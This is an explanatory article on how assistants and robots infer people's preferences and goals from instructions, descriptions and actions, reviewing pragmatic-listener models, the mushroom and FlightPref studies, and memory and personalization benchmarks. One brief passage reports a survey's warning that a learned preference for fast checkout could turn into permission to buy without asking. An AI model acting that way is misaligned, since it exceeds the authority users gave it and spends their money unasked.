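When only one trajectory has any value, an instruction's expected reward is proportional to the probability it gives to that trajectory. The two speakers then rank the instructions in the same order, and their choices become identical as β grows. When crossing the rug is terrible, their choices differ. The reward-based owner says "stay" almost half the time because it carries no risk to the rug, even though it excludes the owner's favorite route. Raising β doesn't remove the difference. A perfectly rational reward-based owner always says "avoid the rug", while the standard speaker still says "go to the goal" half the time.

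The claim of equivalence is therefore too strong for the standard model, though it is fair for the wider family, in which the speaker can maximise any utility. The speaker who first chooses a trajectory and then describes it in true and preferably specific words uses the standard rule with β = 1, and that speaker's words led the robot to different beliefs about the owner.

### True words and useful words

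In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern of agreement and disagreement in simulations. A listener picks one of several objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knows these values and can send one message, such as "blue is worth −2". When one object was worth 100 and the others were worth nothing, informative and reward-based speakers behaved identically and sent only true messages. Noise in a reward-based speaker's choice hardly matters when one object's value is that large.

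Then the researchers gave the colours and shapes a range of values and ran through all 84 ways of showing the listener three of nine objects:

| What the speaker maximises | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Reward from the three objects shown | Average reward across all sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listener's accuracy | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The chance of the best choice | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
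| The listener's expected reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The informative speaker picked true messages at random, many of which were irrelevant to the available objects. The other speakers chose relevant features and exaggerated their values. Saying that circles are worth 2 when they are worth 1 can steer the listener to the right object now but a wrong one later.

A robot that takes an exaggeration literally can make the same mistake. Suppose the owner assigns a reward of −1 to crossing the rug and −0.5 to taking the detour. If the owner reports the reward for crossing accurately, a robot that chooses noisily (with a rationality coefficient of 1) takes the detour 62% of the time. If the owner exaggerates and says the reward for crossing is −4, the robot takes the detour 97% of the time. But in the bedroom, where the detour has a reward of −3, the misled robot takes it 73% of the time,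 even though the owner would much rather it crossed.

Exaggeration is less useful when one message has to serve many situations. When Sumers and colleagues had simulated speakers choose a message for all nine objects at once, the speaker that maximised expected reward sent true messages 53% of the time, and the average reward across sets of three rose to 0.95. Without noise, this speaker always sent true messages. The speaker that aimed only at the single best object still sent false messages half the time. People seem to need less incentive to be truthful than these simulated speakers, since Sumers and colleagues later found that people regularly chose true descriptions when exaggerations would have produced more reward.

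Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, give the speaker both aims. They argue that a long dispute over Grice's maxims of truthfulness and relevance arose because earlier models had speakers care about either the listener's beliefs or the listener's actions. For instructions, a simple version of such a speaker maximises

$$U(\lambda) = \omega \ln \psi(\xi^* \mid \lambda) + (1 - \omega)\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)]$$

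where ξ* is the trajectory the speaker has in mind and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on truthfulness. Take the owner who finds crossing the rug terrible. Any positive weight on truthfulness rules out "stay", and the reward term makes "go to the goal" very unattractive. With ω = 0.5 and β = 2, this owner says "avoid the rug" more than 99% of the time, which is what most people would probably say.

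A speaker may also want the listener to reach a particular conclusion, whether or not it is true. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* models this by adding a persuasive term to the speaker's standard utility. When the weight on that term is zero, the model reduces to the standard one. An owner who exaggerates how fragile the rug is would fit this description, and a robot would have to estimate the weight on persuasion before it could discount the exaggeration.

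### Speakers who are not trying to teach

All of these models assume that speakers predict how a listener will respond, but people may choose their words with less thought. An owner who shouts "not the rug!" may be thinking only about the rug, and a robot that treats every choice of words as deliberate will infer things the speaker didn't mean.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study this problem with demonstrations. Their *literal human* acts to get a good result, while their *pedagogic human* acts to show a robot what the reward is. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic. (The word "literal" has a special sense here. Even the literal robot infers a reward from the person's choices.)

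In one example, a person crosses a park where pavement is always acceptable, and a robot is unsure whether grass is too. If grass is fine, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, but a pedagogic human walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person stay on the pavement. If it assumes the human is literal, it raises the probability that grass is off limits to 2/3. If it assumes the human is pedagogic, it becomes certain. That certainty is a mistake if the person was just walking across the park.

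Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is never better than the reverse. Let U be the payoff that the human and the robot share. Its first subscript stands for the human and its second for the robot, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

$$U_{LP} \le U_{LL} \le U_{PL} \le U_{PP}$$

The first inequality holds because the literal robot responds as well as possible to the literal human. The second holds because a pedagogic human teaches a literal robot at least as well as a literal human does, and the third because the pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to the pedagogic human. A literal robot that wrongly assumes the human is literal therefore does at least as well as one that assumes this correctly, but there is no such guarantee for a pedagogic robot that wrongly assumes the human is pedagogic.

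They also tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible rewards. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then cross a different grid, and they also earned money for the learner's points. People in this group more often visited several safe colours, and sometimes looped over safe tiles to make it obvious that they were safe.

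As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred the reward less accurately from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did from people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Differences between people explain part of this. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of people taught as the pedagogic model predicts, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also depart from the model in ways the researchers didn't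 identify.

A more realistic model of people, which mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, predicted the demonstrations much better but did not make the pedagogic robot's guesses about the reward more accurate. Milli and Dragan show why with a toy dataset of two rewards and three signals. One model makes the observed signals four times as probable as the other does, yet gives the true rewards a lower joint probability (0.125 against 0.148). Its advantage comes from better predicting how often people send signals that only one reward could produce. This doesn't help infer the reward, because those signals already identify it.

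These results don't transfer directly to language, because a person who gives a robot an instruction speaks only to influence it, while a person crossing a park has a reason to walk whether or not a robot is watching. A weaker form of the objection still applies, since the speaker may want to influence the robot's next move without thinking about its later beliefs.

Another reply is that the robot can try to work out what kind of speaker it has. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues had 99 people advise tourists on which mushrooms to pick, and collected 2,772 pieces of advice. They compared several listeners by the average reward each would earn on future choices. A listener that took the words literally earned 0.79. Two pragmatic listeners assumed a fixed *speaker's horizon*, the number of future choices the speaker means the advice to guide, and earned 0.83 and 0.91.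 A listener that inferred the horizon along with the reward earned 0.94. This was slightly more than the 0.93 earned by a listener that knew which horizon the researchers had assigned, probably because people didn't follow the assigned horizons exactly.

Even the listeners with a fixed and often wrong horizon beat literal interpretation, which seems to contradict Milli and Dragan, but the literal listener in the mushroom study is much weaker than their literal robot. When told to pick a mushroom that isn't there, the listener chooses at random. The safer assumption in Milli and Dragan's sense is that the speaker wanted a good result and was not trying to teach. A robot can assume this and still learn from the words.

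### Whether language models make these inferences

A robot that interprets instructions with a language model may do much of this reasoning without a separate pragmatic model. *On the Same Wavelength?* uses a party game in which a speaker gives a clue such as "early winter" and a listener guesses the intended number on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). On 100 such problems, with 40 human guesses for each, the largest language models guessed about as accurately as people did. Using the models' guesses as the literal listener and adding the other steps of the rational speech acts model did not significantly improve the results.

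One likely reason is that a model trained on human conversation has already learned many implicatures, so its first reading isn't literal. The paper also suggests that the models are overconfident as listeners. Adding a pragmatic step to a model that has already learned an implicature could count the same inference twice. If Bob's first reading of "some" already gives a probability of 1/9 to Alice having eaten every cookie, another round with β = 1 lowers it to about 0.05. That is right if Alice expected Bob to reason this far, but otherwise it makes him too confident that she left some. A robot whose language model already takes "do not go into the water" to mean "walk along the bank" runs the same risk.

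Practice can improve these inferences in smaller models. *PragReST* trained models to consider alternatives, using practice questions that the models wrote and filtered themselves. Average accuracy across three tests of implied meaning rose by 5.37 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 5.50 for Qwen3-14B, which brought the larger model to within a point of human scores on all three. The same training without the instruction to compare alternatives raised the larger model's average by about 3 points.

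On one test, cases of missed intent fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal answers from 30 to 15, but inferences that the context didn't support did not become less common. A robot that made this kind of error while learning a reward from instructions could form a false belief about what its owner values.

Choosing the right action is harder than answering questions about meaning. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, used 400 household scenes described in text, in which a person does several things and then makes a vague request such as "hand me the dusty one". The robot has to identify the right object. FISER prompts a language model to infer the person's goal and then plan an action. CEMIR instead adds a generated story and picture for each thing the person did. The averages below cover four models, from the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to GPT-5:

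| What the robot needs to work out | Success with FISER | Success with CEMIR |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the words say | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| The person's goal, from their earlier actions | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| The goal, and why the person chose those words | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| A preference that the scene doesn't fully reveal | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The two methods did not differ significantly for any model at any level. This makes sense because the stories and pictures came from the same text and could add no new facts. GPT-5 scored 81% to 83% on the literal requests but only about 18% once it had to infer a goal. Most of the drop therefore occurred before the tasks required reasoning about word choice, so the low scores at later levels don't necessarily show a failure to understand implicatures. They might just reflect trouble with inferring goals from actions. Systems such as CLIPS infer goals by explicitly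 combining evidence from actions and instructions.

A good listener also has to know when to stop drawing an inference. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tests this with a block-building game and two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Both sometimes leave out a colour or a number, as in "stack three green blocks" followed by "build a yellow stack". A listener would naturally guess that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. This kind of guess is always right for Pia, but for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives 8 complete instructions, and the builder sees the intended structure after every attempt.

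Bila and colleagues tested three models from 2025 and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. All three built more than 95% of the fully described structures correctly, with high confidence whoever was speaking. When Pia's instructions were incomplete, they made the natural guess between 89% and 98% of the time. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 made it 79% of the time and its confidence fell by 0.6 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made it 70% of the time and its confidence fell by 0.28 points. Claude Opus 4.5 still made it 92.4% of the time, and its confidence fell by only 0.1 points. Lisa's effect on Gemini also persisted after it switched to Pia, which rarely happened with human participants.

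In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Asking therefore secures 5 points, while a guess with probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 on average, so asking is better only when p is below 0.75. A builder who has learned how the speakers differ should ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia.

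| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to that strategy. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had tracked the speakers best, asked almost no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction and lost about 59 of the 200 points available with Pia as a result. Human participants could also ask questions, although they received no answers. The 40 who asked at least one did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. When Bila and colleagues had the models compare the two speakers afterwards, all of them noticed that Pia was easier to follow, but they wrongly attributed this to Lisa leaving out information more often. Both speakers had left out the same amount of information,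 but only Pia's omissions were safe to fill in from context.

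## Requests for now and statements of lasting preference

A traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just want to arrive early and be using the airline's name to identify the earliest flight. The assistant should book the same flight either way, but the traveller's reason matters if next week's JetBlue flight lands at midnight.

An instruction such as "book the JetBlue flight" specifies part of the machine's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. It covers only the cases where that flight is available. A description such as "JetBlue is good" constrains the reward instead, so it is relevant to every list of flights the traveller sees. The difference is often unclear in ordinary speech. People mostly say "I'd like the JetBlue flight" to get a flight booked, even though it sounds like a statement about their taste.

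### The mushroom guide

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues argue that whether a request or a statement of preference is better depends on how many decisions it has to guide. In their example, a guide advises a tourist who is about to pick one mushroom from a patch of three. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures, and a mushroom's reward is the value of its colour plus the value of its texture. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid surface 0 and stripes −1. The guide knows these values, but the tourist doesn't. No pick affects the next (a setup called a *contextual bandit*), so a trajectory is a single pick and nobody has to plan ahead.

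The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom". A literal tourist takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. The guide can instead state the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2". The tourist then assumes that the other features are worth nothing on average and chooses noisily, with a rationality coefficient of 3.

If s is the patch in front of them, the *present utility* of an utterance λ is the average reward of what the tourist picks there. Its *future utility* is the same average taken over all the patches the tourist might visit later:

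$$U_{\text{now}}(\lambda, s) = \sum_{\xi \in s} \psi(\xi \mid \lambda, s)\, r(\xi), \qquad U_{\text{future}}(\lambda) = \sum_{s'} P(s')\, U_{\text{now}}(\lambda, s')$$

The grounding function ψ now depends on the patch as well as the words. Of the H decisions within the speaker's horizon, one is the patch in view and the other H − 1 are unknown, so the speaker weights the two utilities accordingly:

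$$U_H(\lambda, s) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{now}}(\lambda, s) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(\lambda)$$

The speaker then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among utterances, with U_H as the value of each.

Suppose the patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). Four of the things the guide could say have these values:

| Utterance | H = 1 | H = 3 | H = 10 |
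|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 0.74 | 1.12 |

The instruction is best at H = 1 because it names the best mushroom. But only a third of random patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the others the tourist has to guess. "Green is worth 2" is useless in this patch, which has no green mushroom, but 76% of patches have at least one. "Blue is worth −2" is best at intermediate values of H because it steers the tourist away from the worst mushroom here and also helps later.

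Simulations over all 84 possible patches gave the same pattern. At H = 1, instructions produced the highest possible average reward, 1.75. Descriptions came close, because with only three mushrooms in a patch, a single feature often picks out the best one. Instructions had a larger advantage when each patch held five mushrooms. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulated speakers who could use either kind of sentence gave only descriptions once H was above 2.

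### Inferring the horizon along with the reward

A listener who knows H can infer the reward from the speaker's choice with Bayes' rule. A listener who doesn't can treat the horizon as one more unknown and sum over it:

$$P(\theta \mid \lambda, s) \propto P(\theta) \sum_{H} P(H)\, P(\lambda \mid \theta, s, H)$$

Whether the speaker gives an instruction or states what something is worth is therefore a clue about the horizon. Suppose a listener already knew what mushrooms are worth, considered H = 1 and H = 4 equally likely, and assumed β = 3 with the four utterances above as the choice set. Hearing "take the spotted red mushroom" would make the listener 84% sure that H = 1, while hearing "blue is worth −2" would make it 74% sure that H = 4. The full calculation does this for every candidate reward at once.

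A mistake about the horizon changes what the listener learns about the reward. If a guide thinking only of the current patch (H = 1) says "take the spotted red mushroom," the listener learns only that this mushroom beats the other two in the patch. The same instruction suggests that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere if the guide is thinking of many future patches. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, when speakers had H = 1, listeners who assumed a longer horizon did worse than listeners who took the words literally. Listeners who inferred the horizon drew more cautious conclusions and avoided that loss.

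### Testing the model on people

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people as guides and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists. An itinerary told the guide whether the tourist would visit only the visible patch or go on alone to one or three more, so the horizon H was 1, 2 or 4 patches. Guides chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They favoured instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at longer horizons, and 93 of the 99 used both kinds at least once.

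The researchers compared the listeners' future rewards and also let them keep learning from experience by picking 25 mushrooms and seeing the reward of each. *Regret* is the total reward a listener lost over those picks compared with always taking the best mushroom.

| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
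| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the assigned H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Assuming H = 4 hurt performance only slightly here, although assuming too long a horizon hurt it substantially in the simulations. This may be because about two thirds of the tourists had more than one patch to visit. The listener that knew the assigned horizon had the lowest regret, even though the one that inferred it had a slightly higher future reward. The listener that inferred H was less certain of its conclusions, and the researchers suspect that this slowed its later learning.

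Reasoning about the speaker helped only with instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, the listener that inferred H earned 0.42 more on average than the literal listener, but on the 1,569 descriptions it earned 0.07 less. A literal listener can do very little with an instruction in a patch without the named mushroom, so considering why the guide gave the instruction can help a lot. A description already gives a value that the listener can use in any patch. Taking descriptions literally and reasoning about the speaker only for instructions would have raised the overall figure from 0.94 to about 0.98.

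Inferences from descriptions went wrong because the model assumes that speakers exaggerate. In the example patch, "spots are worth 2" is false, but it makes the noisy tourist more decisive, raising present utility from 0.82 to 0.99 and future utility from 0.56 to 0.64. A listener who expects such exaggeration may hear "spots are worth 1" and still find 2 plausible. That suspicion was misplaced because the guides preferred true descriptions, which the model did not predict. The training may have encouraged their honesty, since participants had to pass a quiz on the exact value of every feature before starting.

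### Naming a flight or describing a taste

Lin and colleagues represent the JetBlue traveller's two possible motives as a mixture. If s is the list of flights on offer,

$$P(\lambda \mid \theta, s) = \alpha \sum_{\xi \in s} P(\lambda \mid \xi, s)\, P(\xi \mid \theta, s) + (1 - \alpha)\, P(\lambda \mid \theta)$$

The term with weight α describes a traveller who has picked a flight and chooses words that single it out. The other term describes a traveller who states a preference regardless of which flights are on today's list. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's nearsightedness.

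Suppose one traveller likes JetBlue and another likes to arrive early. Today's JetBlue flight is also the earliest, so both want it. With probability α, the speaker is only naming the flight and is equally likely to say "the JetBlue flight" or "the early flight". Otherwise, the speaker is describing a lasting preference and mentions what they like. If the assistant initially considers both travellers equally likely and hears "the JetBlue flight", it should believe that the speaker likes JetBlue with probability 1 − α/2. This probability is 50% when α = 1, so the assistant has learned nothing about which traveller is speaking. It is 75% when α = 0.5 and 100% when α = 0.

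To test the model, Lin and colleagues built FlightPref, a collection of 2,568 utterances from 813 games between pairs of online workers. One player, the user, received a secret reward function with weights on eight features of a flight, such as price, airline and arrival time. In each of six rounds, the players saw three new flights. The user described the best one in the first round, and in later rounds the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20. Users therefore had reason to teach the assistant what they liked as well as get the current flight booked. Some wrote "one stop that is short", and others tried to list everything they cared about.

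The main measure was *held-out accuracy*. After each round, the researchers generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the inferred reward picked the flight that was truly best. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learns only from the flight that the words name (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Learns only from the words as a description (α = 0) | 57.8% |
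| Learns from both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |
| Uses whichever of the first two models is better in each round | 62.9% |

The full model clearly beats the one that learns only from flights, which is how earlier work treated language. Its lead over the description model is just 1.3 percentage points, and when the researchers grouped the results by the number of utterances heard, the lead was statistically significant only from five utterances on. These figures come from the 91 highest-scoring games, so they probably overstate how well the method would do with ordinary pairs of players.

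The last row of the table is an upper limit, because choosing the better model in each round requires knowing the true reward. It still shows that some utterances are mostly about today's flight and others mostly about general preferences. The wording does not always reveal which kind an utterance is. For "the cheaper the better", for example, the system learned more from the flight than from the words, even though the phrase sounds like a general preference.

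Because α is fixed, the full model also cannot learn from one sentence to the next that one traveller tends to describe tastes while another just points at flights. It could learn this if it treated α as an unknown property of each person, as Sumers and colleagues treat H.

Misunderstood sentences also reduce accuracy. The base listener, the component that works out which flight the words refer to, was right 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped every round in which it was wrong, the full model's lead over the description model after six observations grew from 2 to 6 percentage points. An assistant couldn't skip these rounds by itself because it can't detect its own misunderstandings, but a traveller who clicks on the flight while describing it would remove the error.

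Models that estimated how likely each kind of speaker would be to say these words, rather than something else, were also 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than models that predicted the reward directly from the words.

### Assigned preferences and single choices

Both studies assigned people their preferences. The guides learned the value of every colour and texture, and the users in FlightPref could see their weights. The results show that a machine can recover much of a preference from someone who knows that preference exactly. Real travellers may not know how much an early arrival is worth to them, so what they say may contain less information. An assistant could predict their preferences about price more easily, though, because most people like to pay less. FlightPref drew weights at random, so its users were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones.

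Focusing on single choices also makes instructions seem to generalise less well than they can. Each instruction in the mushroom study named one kind of mushroom. The guides had no option such as "take any green mushroom you see", which would have a future utility of 1.29, slightly more than the 1.28 of "green is worth 2". A household instruction such as "stay off the rugs" likewise applies in every room. The finding that instructions suit short horizons is therefore partly due to how specific the study's instructions were.

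In tasks with many steps, a speaker can also choose how much of the task to specify, from a single movement to an overall goal. Neither study includes this choice, so neither shows how well a listener can infer the horizon from it.

### Feedback in people's own words

Studies that give people a menu of sentences also can't show which kinds of sentence they would choose on their own. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* let them type freely. In 104 pairs, one player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, while the other could see what each shape was worth and sent messages between rounds. In 63% of rounds, the messages evaluated what the first player had just done, as in "keep it up excellent". Descriptions like "I think yellow is bad" appeared in 34%, and instructions, mostly in hindsight ("top left would have been better"), in only 6%. Specifying the best set of shapes to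 collect was harder than saying which shapes were good.

Teachers began with descriptions and moved toward evaluation as learners improved, then shifted back toward descriptions when learners did badly on the sixth level. The mix of sentences a person uses therefore depends on how much the learner already knows, and neither H nor α represents that knowledge.

The system learned from every kind of message through one equation. It measured how positive or negative the message was, a number ζ, and treated this as a noisy reading of the reward of whatever the message was about:

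$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f \cdot \theta,\ \sigma^2)$$

The vector f holds the features of the learner's last trajectory for an evaluation, the features of the mentioned actions for an instruction, and the named features for a description. A "pragmatic" version added two rules of thumb. It treated a bare phrase such as "pink circles" as praise, and after every message it slightly lowered the value of features the message did not mention.

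In a second experiment with 148 people, learners earned these shares of the highest possible score:

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal version | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic version | 42.8% |
| Human learners, from the original games | 44.3% |

The human learners had a slight advantage because they could see their scores. In a separate test on new levels, the pragmatic version scored 58.2% when given only descriptions, 50.4% with only evaluations and 31.7% with only instructions. This supports the idea that descriptions carry over best to new situations, although the instructions here were again very specific.

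The rules of thumb helped most with descriptions, whereas reasoning about the speaker made descriptions slightly less useful in the mushroom study. This is probably because the menus in that study made every guide state a number, while people typing freely often named a feature without saying whether it was good. Working out what a speaker meant helps a listener much more when the description leaves something out.

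### Deciding what an assistant should remember

An assistant with a memory has to make the JetBlue decision all the time, because a request it stores as a preference will affect how it handles later requests. Some recent systems store only what people explicitly mark as lasting. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that saves "I usually spend forty dollars" to the user's profile but keeps "only sixty tonight" with tonight's order. The assistant writes to the profile only if a model gives a score of at least 0.8 that the speaker explicitly stated a lasting fact or asked it to remember one. If that score is an accurate probability, the threshold makes sense when storing a passing wish is four times as bad as missing a lasting one. The robot assistant in *CarryOn* (2026) similarly stores "always cook 2 eggs from now on" and ignores "no salt this time".

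Such rules keep a robot from treating one evening's wish as a permanent preference, but they also discard evidence. *CarryOn* counts "I don't want meat today" as a one-off. Suppose a fifth of people are giving up meat and would say this on half of all evenings, while everyone else would say it on one evening in ten. After hearing it once, a robot should be 56% sure that the person is giving up meat. After three evenings in a row, it should be 97% sure, provided the evenings are independent, but a robot that never stores the sentence would treat the third evening like the first.

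Keeping the original conversations avoids this loss. The system that Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *HabitusMem* goes back to the conversation history whenever a new request arrives and writes a fresh set of notes about the user. Lu and colleagues start from a version of Bayes' rule in which the preference itself can change. If θₜ is what the user wants at the time of request λₜ,

$$P(\theta_t \mid \lambda_{1:t}) \propto P(\lambda_t \mid \theta_t) \sum_{\theta_{t-1}} P(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1})\, P(\theta_{t-1} \mid \lambda_{1:t-1})$$

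A request gives the assistant both evidence about the user and a decision to make. When someone asks for weekend ideas, their love of gardening becomes relevant, but the request is no further evidence that they love it. A language model writes each note about the user in words, along with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to (its *scope*) and whether it still holds. The system doesn't calculate how probable each preference is.

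An instruction's scope involves more than how long it lasts. "No coffee after 2pm", an example from *DyadMem* (2026), may hold for life but doesn't apply to coffee at breakfast. The relevant preference may also be someone else's. Under the guidelines in *PersistBench* (2026), an assistant should leave out the user's tastes when the question concerns a friend or a client. The horizon H cannot express these limits because it gives only the number of future decisions the speaker has in mind, not which ones.

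*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much stored preferences affect answers about other situations. The researchers took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and, for each, wrote an open question on the same subject but about a different situation. For example, someone who likes Python for one kind of program might ask which language to use for another. Six language models each answered every question ten times. With the full conversation history, all ten answers were equivalent for about 9.5% of the questions. With memory systems that had processed that history, the share rose to about 34%, and entropy, which measures how varied the answers were, fell by 34.7% on average. Processing the conversations apparently makes the preference more prominent and its original situation less so. The results don't show that the narrower answers were wrong, since a person who likes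 Python in one setting may well want it in another.

### Knowing the scope and acting on it

Recording a preference's scope doesn't guarantee that the assistant will respect it. Lu and colleagues tested this with short invented histories, ten for each condition. In one condition, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with their partner, then asked about an occasion when they would be alone. The notes included the restriction every time. A Qwen model that read the notes answered all ten questions correctly, but a DeepSeek model answered only two correctly. In another condition, the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference. The notes included this request every time, but one model answered only one question correctly and the other only two.

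Language models may use preferences in an answer even when they can tell that those preferences don't belong there. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models a request and a list of the user's preferences, some of which didn't belong in the answer. Gemma-4-31B-it correctly rejected 99% of those when asked only to sort the preferences, but when asked to write the answer, it used them so heavily that a judge scored this leakage at 9.44 out of 10. Making models sort before answering reduced the leakage but often made the sorting worse. For example, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct's rate of correct rejections fell from 84% to 19%.

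Jang and colleagues traced this to a bias in the models' scores. When the prompt said that an answer would follow, the scores shifted toward applying every preference, but the models' ability to tell the two groups apart barely changed. Subtracting a constant from the scores reduced the leakage and mostly preserved the preferences that belonged. *OP-Bench* (2026) offers another partial explanation. Models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

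Part of the problem is what developers have measured. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey from June, criticizes benchmarks for treating stronger adherence to preferences as always better. It warns that a preference for fast checkout, learned over many purchases, could turn into permission to buy without asking. *PairPref* (2026) tests for restraint directly by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. An assistant that always books JetBlue would pass only one of the two cases.

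## Reading instructions together with actions

A driver sees a semi-autonomous car heading for a traffic cone, turns the wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" The turn moves the car away from the cone, but also off the centre of its lane and perhaps closer to a puddle. The movement alone doesn't show which of these changes the driver wanted. The instruction shows that the cones matter, but not how much distance is enough or how far out of the lane the driver would go to get it. The driver turned the wheel only so far, which roughly indicates both.

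Actions can also fill in what a request leaves out. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe a person who puts three plates on a table and then asks a robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but three of each is the obvious answer because there are three plates.

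### Goals, plans and reward functions

The robot could infer a *goal* from this scene, meaning a set of end states the person wants, such as those with three complete place settings on the table. It could infer a *plan*, in which the person handles the plates and the robot fetches the cutlery. Or it could infer something about the person's reward function, such as how much they mind waiting.

A robot that knows only the plan is stuck if the cutlery drawer is empty, while one that knows the goal can look in the dishwasher. The goal no longer applies the next evening, when there are five guests, but a reward function still does. It also covers trade-offs, such as whether to wash some forks by hand or make everyone wait. A goal is a simple reward function that gives 1 to the end states the person wants and 0 to everything else. Goals are easier to infer because there are fewer candidates, but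 a robot that has inferred one still doesn't know which ways of reaching it the person would prefer.

### Working back from a request to a goal

CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system, infers people's goals by inferring their plans. One of its two test settings is a grid game where a person wants one of four gems. Coloured doors block the way, and each opens only with a key of the same colour. A robot can fetch keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems. The person takes a few steps and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?", although there may be three red keys on the map.

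CLIPS assumes that such a request comes about in five steps:

1. The person has a goal g. At first, all four gems are equally likely.
2. They work out a joint plan π, which covers their own actions and the robot's. The plan is Boltzmann-rational, so cheaper ways of reaching the gem are more probable.
3. They pick out the salient actions in the plan, the ones worth mentioning. The researchers defined these in advance as picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors.
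4. They combine a random selection of up to three salient actions into a command c, such as "hand over a key that is red".
5. They express the command as a sentence λ. A language model that has seen 18 examples of commands with matching sentences supplies the probability of the wording.

Several commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up their probabilities:

$$P(\lambda \mid \pi) = \sum_c P(\lambda \mid c)\, P(c \mid \pi)$$

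Nobody asks the language model what the person wants. It only has to score a sentence as a wording of a given command, and in the gem game a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters did this well enough. Bayes' rule does the rest. If a person in state sₜ takes the action aₜʰ, then

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(\lambda_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

The factor for λₜ matters only at steps where the person speaks.

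This speaker first decides what to do and then chooses the words, without comparing possible commands. What the speaker leaves out is still evidence. Suppose one gem requires the robot only to hand over a red key, while another also requires a blue key and an unlocked door. The first plan allows one command, while the second allows seven, one for each combination of one or more of its three actions. If those seven are equally likely, "pass me the red key" is seven times as probable under the first plan. Other evidence can outweigh this. In one test problem, the person asked for a single red key but needed two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picked up both.

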